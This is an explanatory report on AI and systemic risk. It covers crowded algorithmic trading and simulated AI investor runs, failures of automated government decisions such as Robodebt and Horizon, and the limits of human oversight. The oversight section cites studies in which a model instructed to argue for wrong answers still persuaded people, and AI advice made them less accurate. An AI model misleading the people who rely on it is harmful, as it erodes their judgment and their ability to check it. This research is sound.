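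### August 2007 and May 2010

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suffered heavy losses, although the stock market as a whole showed little sign of trouble at first. These funds bought shares that their models rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive. Because the models were similar, many funds had placed the same bets, mostly with borrowed money.

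Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, infer that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then had to cut their own positions to limit their borrowing, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo calculated that a simple strategy of this type, using borrowed money, would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. The rapid recovery suggests that prices had moved because of forced selling rather than bad news about the companies.

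No authority stopped the selling. It seems to have ended once funds had cut their positions enough, and investors with spare cash could then buy at good prices. The following Monday, Goldman Sachs announced that it and outside investors were putting $3 billion into one of its funds. Regulators did not write new trading rules in response, but after the wider financial crisis the United States began requiring large hedge fund managers to report their borrowing and exposures confidentially. These reports help regulators look for crowded bets that no single fund can see.

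The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. According to a joint report by the two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, it began in earnest when an investment company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

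Automated traders in individual shares then paused because prices looked wrong. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left so few buyers that some shares in large companies sold for a cent. Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders in the futures market did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash did not require them to panic.

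An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, most prices recovered within about 20 minutes, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with limits on how far a share's price can move within a few minutes. They also banned the placeholder offers that had led to one-cent sales and lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent.

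These rules work when prices fall suddenly and everyone can see it. They would have helped little in 2007, when some share prices rose as others fell and each fund could see only its own losses.

### A simulated run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulated AI investors who had to decide whether to pull out of a fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can either take out their money now or wait. Anyone who leaves now gets 1. To pay that, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it is selling in a hurry, so every departure leaves less for those who stay. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays gets

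2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing. If θ is 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1.00 if 20 people leave, and 0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors leave. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if enough others stay too. When θ is below 0.5, leaving is better whatever the others do, and when it is above 0.77, staying is.

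#### Investors that learn by trial and error

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps one score for leaving and one for staying at each level of θ, and usually chooses the option with the higher score. After each choice, it moves that option's score a tenth of the way towards the amount it just received. The 30 algorithms trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this training 25 times. The algorithms coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

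The researchers then added a risk of default by making θ the probability that the fund would pay out. With θ at 0.8 and nobody leaving, the fund pays 2 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. The average payout is 1.6, the same as before, so an investor who cares only about average returns should behave the same way. But the algorithms now left at values of θ up to about 0.85, including values at which staying was the better choice even if everyone else left.

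Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose an algorithm's score for staying is 1.6. One default reduces it to 1.44, and five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for leaving. The algorithm then leaves, and it collects evidence that could correct its score only when it tries staying at random, which it does less often as training continues. Similarly, a bank that stops lending to boat owners after a few bad loans can't learn whether other boat owners would repay.

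Making defaults less severe helped prevent runs. When a failed fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the algorithms stopped leaving at a θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only delayed the run.

#### Investors that reason in words

The researchers also gave the decision to 30 separate copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They all left the fund when it was weak and stayed when it was strong. The risk of default made almost no difference, because the model calculated average returns instead of learning from bad experiences.

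When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, the copies disagreed, even though they had all received identical instructions at a setting meant to minimize randomness. With θ at 0.55, some copies predicted in their written reasoning that other investors would stay, while other copies assumed the worst or treated both choices as equally likely. Arithmetic errors did not cause the disagreement. In the version with default risk, the copies calculated that leaving would become worthwhile once an average of 13.6 others had left, close to the correct number of 13.3.

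This counts against the simplest version of the monoculture worry, since 30 copies of one model did not all leave at once. But their disagreement makes it hard for a fund manager to tell how much cash to keep ready. The outcome became easier to predict when each copy received a slightly different private estimate of θ. All 30 copies then reasoned that the others would leave if their own estimates were low enough. With θ at 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, which was close to the theoretical prediction.

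The experiment used one language model and a single decision, with no market price to watch and no chance to reconsider. The results also depended on wording, as copies of the model left less often when the instructions described the same choice without mentioning funds or money. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a plain-language summary, Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI can itself cause instability, and suggest that markets may need circuit breakers to curb mass withdrawals.

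### Do language models follow the crowd?

The copies of R1 had to guess what others would do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, tested what language models do when they can see earlier trades. It repeated a 2009 experiment in which finance professionals had been the traders.

In the simpler version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private hint about which it is, and the hint is right 70 per cent of the time. The trader also sees what earlier traders did, then buys, sells or does nothing. If a trader follows the crowd regardless of their own hint, later traders can't infer the hint from what that trader did, so an early mistake can survive even though many people have evidence against it.

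In the other version, there is usually no news and the asset is simply worth 50. Traders who receive a hint know that there has been news, but the computer setting the price does not. Hansen and Lee's slides from June 2026 give these results, with the AI figures averaged over four models:

| | Professionals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler version: followed their own hint | 46% | 61% |
| Simpler version: made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
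| Uncertain news: followed their own hint | 51% | 97% |
| Uncertain news: made the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd in either version, and when they ignored their hints, they traded against it. Professionals followed the crowd in about 5 or 6 per cent of decisions.

This independence was partly a mistake. When there may have been no news, the price reacts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. Following the crowd was the best choice in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but they never did it. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price had risen to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its own hint, valuing the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. The earlier trades raised the correct values to 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

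When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make the most profitable decisions, the models followed the crowd 47 per cent of the time and their own hints only 19 per cent. Their average profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15. An investment firm would want that extra profit, so the original result may be a poor guide to how firms will use AI. Following the crowd for good reasons doesn't make a sell-off any smaller. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that extreme losses grow when traders act together, whether or not it is rational for each of them.

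The models also made some human-like mistakes. They traded in the wrong direction 25 per cent of the time when red meant good news and green meant bad news, but never when the colours had their usual meanings. All four models were much older than today's best, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### Common news and common limits

Traders who pay no attention to one another can still sell together if they all read the same news. This happened in a simulated market where Ross and colleagues gave every AI trader the same false comments. When the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120, the traders had an estimate showing it was underpriced, but many believed the comments and sold.

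The traders also began with the same amounts of cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar moments and reacted in similar ways, whatever model they used. Ross and colleagues conclude that mixing models from different companies removes the similarity that comes from a model's design, but not the similarity that comes from shared news and limits.

### Shared opinions or shared selling rules?

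*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a larger market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. The simulation used historical stock returns for 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. The agents were sets of rules rather than language models, and their effect on prices was also simulated.

Kohli, an independent researcher, first estimated how independent the agents' opinions would be.

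1. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use. With the market divided as it was, two agents chosen at random would use the same provider 66 per cent of the time.
2. If they use different providers, Kohli assumes that the opinions they get from their models have a correlation of 0.48, based on Ross and colleagues' results.
3. Kohli also assumes that 60 per cent of the variation in an agent's opinions comes from its model and the rest from its client's circumstances.
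4. The average correlation is therefore 0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48) = 0.49.

Millions of such agents are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors, according to the formula for the effective number of decision-makers. That number would rise to only 3.5 even if there were a huge number of equally popular providers.

To measure the risk of a crash, Kohli looked at five-day falls caused by the agents and found the size that only the worst 1 per cent exceeded. It was 0.6 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. But it did not rise as the agents became more dependent on a single provider.

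This happened because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one company to another. An agent that prefers one share sells another to buy it, so shared opinions produce crowded bets, as in August 2007, without pushing down the whole market. The whole market falls when agents sell shares of every kind at once, which their safety rules made them do. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30 per cent halved their holdings after a client had lost 15 per cent. Each rule protects an individual client, but together the rules cause a wave of selling.

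Speed made this worse. Kohli compared the agents, which checked risks daily and traded immediately, with an older type of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older adviser's.

Kohli then tested several remedies with agents managing 5 per cent of the market:

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
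|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No detectable change |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Spreading each trade over ten days | −36% |
| Giving agents different risk thresholds | −52% |
| Capping the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
| Five-day trading, different thresholds and the cap together | −63% |

The combination did no measurable harm to clients. It reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

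Having several providers helped when only one of them failed. When false information reached only the dominant provider's model, which served 80 per cent of agents, the market fell by 1.05 per cent. When it reached only one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19 per cent. But when it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent, however the agents were divided among providers.

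These tests also limit what we can conclude from the null result. In Kohli's other simulations, concentration did not harm the wider market because the shared opinions were mainly about which shares to own. If one popular model wrongly advised millions of clients to leave the stock market altogether, that shared opinion would cause a sell-off. Kohli's model also leaves out investors who might anticipate the selling. They could reduce the fall by buying cheap shares, or deepen it by selling first.

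#### A danger that volatility does not reveal

In Kohli's simulation, yearly volatility was 19.5 per cent without AI agents and 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would see almost no warning.

The danger appeared in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the real returns from 2020 with simulated agents managing 10 per cent of the market, the largest fall grew from about 40 per cent to 48 per cent. With the combined remedies, the fall grew by only 2.5 percentage points. In a replay of the slower crash of 2008, the agents made the low point about 1.5 percentage points less severe. They had sold early and begun buying again before the market bottomed.

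### When the effects multiply

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives shared models a larger role in market-wide losses. It is separate from the European Systemic Risk Board report by Cecchetti and colleagues, which has the same main title. In the paper's mathematical model, AI investors share some of their errors, and those errors can become partly self-fulfilling. If a shared error lowers share prices, companies can find it harder to borrow, which harms their business. AI systems retrained on the new data then make more pessimistic forecasts, and prices fall again.

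If each fall causes another that is *r* times as large, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

Meng and Chen estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. They calculate it as

*r* = φρβ / λ′

where φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is the strength of the feedback, and λ′ is how far a given trade moves the price. Because the factors multiply, doubling both similarity and feedback quadruples *r* if nothing else changes. If that raised *r* from 0.1 to 0.4, a 1 per cent fall would grow to 1.67 per cent instead of 1.11 per cent. If either similarity or feedback were zero, there would be no amplification at all.

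Dependence on AI, which does not appear directly in the formula, makes the situation harder to reverse because people who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to judge investments themselves. In Meng and Chen's simulation, investors took about eight years to converge on AI and more than 15 years to move away from it after the pressure to conform ended.

Because the formula divides *r* by λ′, it implies that amplification is greatest where trades move prices least, which is hard to accept. But in Kohli's model, a chain of selling gets worse when trades move prices more. That better fits the Flash Crash, in which shares with almost no buyers fell furthest.

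Slowing trades down also had different effects in the two simulations. Spreading sales over several days helped in Kohli's, while Meng and Chen found that "speed bumps" for fast traders made matters worse, because those traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. Both results could be right, since delaying a client's sale leaves buyers in the market, whereas driving away fast traders may remove them.

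#### What investors' real holdings show

Meng and Chen also studied real market data from the quarterly reports that large US investment managers file with the SEC. They scored the similarity of each pair of portfolios from 0, for no shared holdings, to 1, for identical portfolios. The average score was 0.089 from 2013 to late 2016 and 0.100 from then until the end of 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38 to 52 per cent. In mid-2020, during the pandemic, the average similarity reached 0.131.

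Portfolios did become somewhat more alike, but the filings do not record whether AI chose the shares. The growth of index funds and of a few giant technology companies could also have made portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen ran several checks for such explanations, and describe their evidence that AI was responsible as suggestive rather than definitive. Their figures for price movements within a day during crashes come from their model, because they did not have the trading records.

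Quarterly holdings also cannot show whether investors sold in the same hour. Kohli proposes that investment platforms add up their clients' trades and give regulators only the total, with random noise added to protect privacy. In 240 simulated economies, an index based on AI agents' total trading, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move those prices predicted 56 per cent of the variation in later extreme losses, while the concentration of AI providers predicted none of it.

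## What happens to complaints when an automated system decides?

A wrong decision about one family's benefits may be visible only to that family. To correct it, somebody has to object, and the objection has to reach a person who can change the rule. Official inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have traced what happened to such objections after public bodies automated part of their work.

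### Robodebt

Australia reduces many people's benefits according to what they earn each fortnight. Robodebt was a scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

#### An average that nobody earned

The tax office had records of what an employer had paid someone over a period longer than a fortnight, often a whole year. Robodebt's program divided that sum evenly between the fortnights in the period and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

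Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The employer reports $13,000, which the program spreads over 26 fortnights at $500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300, the student appears to have received $100 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the bill is $1,430, although the student declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The commission's expert pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

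#### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and benefit records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted each person, and could require the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt. Anyone who didn't reply, or whose explanation the system did not accept, could get a bill based on averaged income.

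By late 2016 the scheme was sending 20,000 letters a week. Officials had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. The scheme reviewed about the previous five years, but the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Others logged in and confirmed that their yearly total was right, without being warned that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

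#### Objections from inside

The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was in charge of policy. In December 2014, before the scheme existed, Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff agreed. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, one of them drafted an email in January 2015 warning that neither current policy nor legislation supported the plan, but the final wording was milder. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, also emailed her concerns.

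In February, ministers received a document saying that the law would need to change. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the departments were preparing the proposal.

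Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began reporting the problem to her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of Human Services that the department was raising debts that did not exist (*Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*, The Canberra Times). Taylor had seen the files and could explain the fault in plain words, but nothing changed, and she resigned that July.

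The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017 after weeks of press reports about false debts. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Wilson, who had herself questioned averaging in 2015, intentionally misled him. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, for lack of admissible evidence. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 concluded that the system met legal requirements, and ministers then quoted it in response to complaints.

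#### Rulings that nobody published

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 its members made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it in particular cases.

The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. The department never appealed to the second level, where a ruling would probably have become public. In May 2018 staff recommended against one appeal, warning that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department obeyed each ruling for the person who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. It justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected the method, though officials should have taken that disagreement as a sign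 that something might be wrong.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions, but it left two unanswered and sent nobody to the hearing. The manager of the appeals branch admitted to the royal commission that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that even a branch of 400 people could not get through the 13,000 decisions the tribunal issued each year.

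Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. An appeals system that treats each mistake as an isolated error can correct individual cases while leaving a harmful rule in place.

#### What ended it

In a draft opinion in August 2018, outside solicitors told Social Services that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalized the draft or acted on it. In 2019, two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September he confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts that way, and it settled the second case.

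Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, by Carney's figures. The Royal Commission reports that the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a settlement that added $475 million in compensation. Money could not undo all of the harm, because several people had taken their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

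### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents an allowance towards childcare, combined a risk-scoring model with an exceptionally harsh rule. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and that staff were not told why a file had scored high.

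A high score led only to a check, but the check could ruin a family financially. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the entire allowance, so a missing receipt for €500 could cost them €10,000.

By 2014 Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, was objecting on behalf of parents in Eindhoven. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. That August the national ombudsman publicly recommended compensation for 232 families. Court appeals did not help, because the highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. By then journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten had turned the affair into a national scandal. A parliamentary inquiry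 published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

### Horizon and the presumption that a computer is right

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran most branches were self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

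Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had been working unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster therefore had to point to a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. A subpostmaster also had no document to prove that the missing money had never existed, whereas someone accused under Robodebt might at least find an old payslip.

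Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In December 2019, after Bates and 554 others had sued, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024, after a television drama about the case.

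Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that some senior people at the Post Office knew Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). He also found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal (BBC News, *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*). The Post Office's chair acknowledged in *We apologise unreservedly* (Railton, 2025) that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

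### How long correction took

| | First dated warning above | Main correction | Delay | Channel that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | December 2014, government lawyers | November 2019, end of debts based on averaging alone | 4 years 11 months | Court cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, parents' lawyer | October 2019, end of the all-or-nothing rule | About 5 years | Press and parliament |
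| Horizon | 2000, subpostmaster | December 2019, High Court ruling | About 19 years | Group lawsuit |

Publicity did not guarantee a quick correction. Australian newspapers were full of reports of false debts from the Robodebt scheme by January 2017, but the scheme ran for nearly three more years. The courts were not reliable either, since judges ended Robodebt but for years made the Dutch childcare benefits scandal worse. It helped that each country had more than one channel for complaints.

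Horizon probably took longest to correct because its errors were scattered. A bug might affect one branch on one day, and many subpostmasters recalled being told that nobody else had a problem. Averaging was the same mistake in every file, so a ruling on a single debt could discredit the whole scheme. This supports the view that a central system's mistakes are easier to correct once somebody with authority accepts them as mistakes.

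### Simple programs and modern AI

These were simple programs, not modern AI. Robodebt did division, Horizon kept accounts, and the Dutch model produced a statistical score. Carney thinks it is "a stretch" to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because it mainly removed people from an existing process.

A current language model could have read payslips, detected that a student's wages had stopped, and explained the calculation. It could also have searched those 13,000 tribunal decisions a year for every ruling on averaging. But the department's lawyers had already reviewed decisions against averaging and found no legal error in them, and the department was still unwilling to act on them.

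Any automated system, however sophisticated, can affect a dangerous number of people before anyone acts. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, ignoring complaints for four years would have exposed about 80,000 files to the mistake. Robodebt raised nearly ten times as many debts in roughly that time. Unexplained decisions, a reversed burden of proof and a budget that depends on the savings can also recur with modern AI. A department that has promised ministers $1.7 billion in savings has a strong reason to reject complaints.

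Australia has since had a similar failure. From April 2022 an automated system unlawfully cancelled unemployment payments. Carney notes that the new tribunal, which has stronger powers to report systemic problems, did not detect the problem. The responsible department belatedly paused the cancellations itself.

### Human offices are inconsistent too

Officials, managers and judges brushed aside all these warnings, and such people ignore complaints about decisions made without computers too. They also treat similar cases differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied US asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another.

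If those two judges had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. If one judge had decided every case, the court would have looked consistent and the problem would have been harder to see. But the difference between the judges did little to help a refused applicant, who could not ask for the other judge, and researchers needed a large database to measure it.

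### Is a biased algorithm easier to repair?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a candidate can always give a respectable reason afterwards, and may believe it. But to build an algorithm, someone has to choose what it should predict, which facts about people it may use, and which past cases it learns from. An investigator can examine each of these choices, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the result changes.

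Mullainathan also worked on a 2019 study that is a good example of repairing a biased program. The program chose patients for extra medical care using a score that predicted how much each would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. When the researchers and the manufacturer tested a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

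Robodebt fits the argument about detection well, since lawyers identified the flaw from a description of the scheme before it began. Repair was also simple in one sense, because a single policy change stopped new averaging debts across the country. But that change came almost five years after the lawyers identified the flaw. Tracing victims was sometimes hard too, because officials had not labelled Robodebt cases. To find the ones that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously even earnings.

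The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the risk model had used citizenship. But removing citizenship from the model would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place, because that rule came from the tax authority's reading of the law.

Horizon fits the argument worst. Some of its faults appeared only in unusual circumstances, so an investigator could not count on exposing them by entering the same figures twice. Fujitsu's error logs contained better evidence, but outside experts could study them properly only after a lawsuit forced their disclosure. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein make their argument conditional on laws that require organizations to keep such records and let investigators see them, but the subpostmasters had no such access when they needed it.

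A government may also refuse to fix a system because of the expense. According to Carney, British ministers refused to change how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treats irregular earnings, partly because rebuilding the system would cost too much.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A recent American case did involve a modern AI model. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants for research and culture, together worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how two young employees of DOGE, the federal cost-cutting project, chose which grants to cancel.

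President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The endowment's staff had already rated each grant's connection to DEI. For each grant they had marked "not applicable", Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT a short description and asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI". The answer had to be yes or no, with a reason, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses.

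Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers survived in a spreadsheet, so a judge could examine the stated reason for each grant a year later. That supports the argument that algorithms are easier to audit. But the stated reasons did not fully explain the cancellations. On the day DOGE first met the endowment's leaders, Cavanaugh had sent them a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, and the acting chairman testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". An auditor who measured only how well ChatGPT recognized DEI would have missed this. Greater accuracy would not have made the cancellations lawful, because the court held that selecting grants by viewpoint was unconstitutional.

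Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had made any such selection. Judge McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted by SDNY Blog. If the argument had succeeded, the grant holders would have had nobody to hold responsible.

The ruling permanently blocked the cancellations on 7 May 2026, about 13 months after the notices went out. One of the plaintiffs, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won a $60,000 grant to spend a year writing a book about a temple theft. The grant was due to end on 30 April, a week before the ruling.

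## Can people still catch and overrule the system's errors?

The two DOGE employees could have overruled any of ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants, but they had not read the applications, so they had little to check the answers against. A person who oversees an AI system has to look at the case properly, know enough to recognize a mistake, and have the power to change the result. AI can weaken any one of these conditions without affecting the others.

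### Attention

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, both known from older systems in aviation. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when the advice is wrong. A lending officer who refuses the boat owner a loan only because the score is low makes the second mistake.

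Many governments have made human review their main protection against bad algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely on automated processing", Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". Green found that most research suggested people could not reliably do the checking these policies require. The policies could even do harm, because an agency could justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that someone would check it, then blame that person when it went wrong.

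Later research has mostly supported Green, including an experiment on the kind of decision the bank makes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases and were no more likely to reject it when it was biased. Using the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

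#### Overruling the right cases

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrules 45 per cent of the decisions, regardless of whether they are right, corrects 45 mistakes but reverses 405 good decisions, so errors rise from 100 to 460. A reviewer who overrules 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones corrects 60 mistakes and reverses 45 good decisions, which leaves 85 errors.

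If a model is wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one to reduce errors. If the model is wrong in only one of every 100, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A more accurate model is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on, and the reviewer has fewer mistakes to practise on.

Judges often overrule algorithms. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In a laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who didn't, but much worse ones than the algorithm alone. But another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. A court might gain from letting those judges overrule the algorithm, if it could identify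 them.

#### Learning when to distrust the system

Reviewers might learn from experience that a system is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

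When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them no more often. The questions were hard. People in a trial run chose the right one of two answers only 47 per cent of the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

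Lending officers may know more about their work than these participants knew about physics, but they get no such feedback on the applicants they refuse. Metaculus forecasters find out how their questions turn out, which may be one reason they showed no clear sign of copying AI errors.

Trying harder helps only a little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, and the researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the results:

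| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44% | 27% |
| With AI advice | 3% | 9% |
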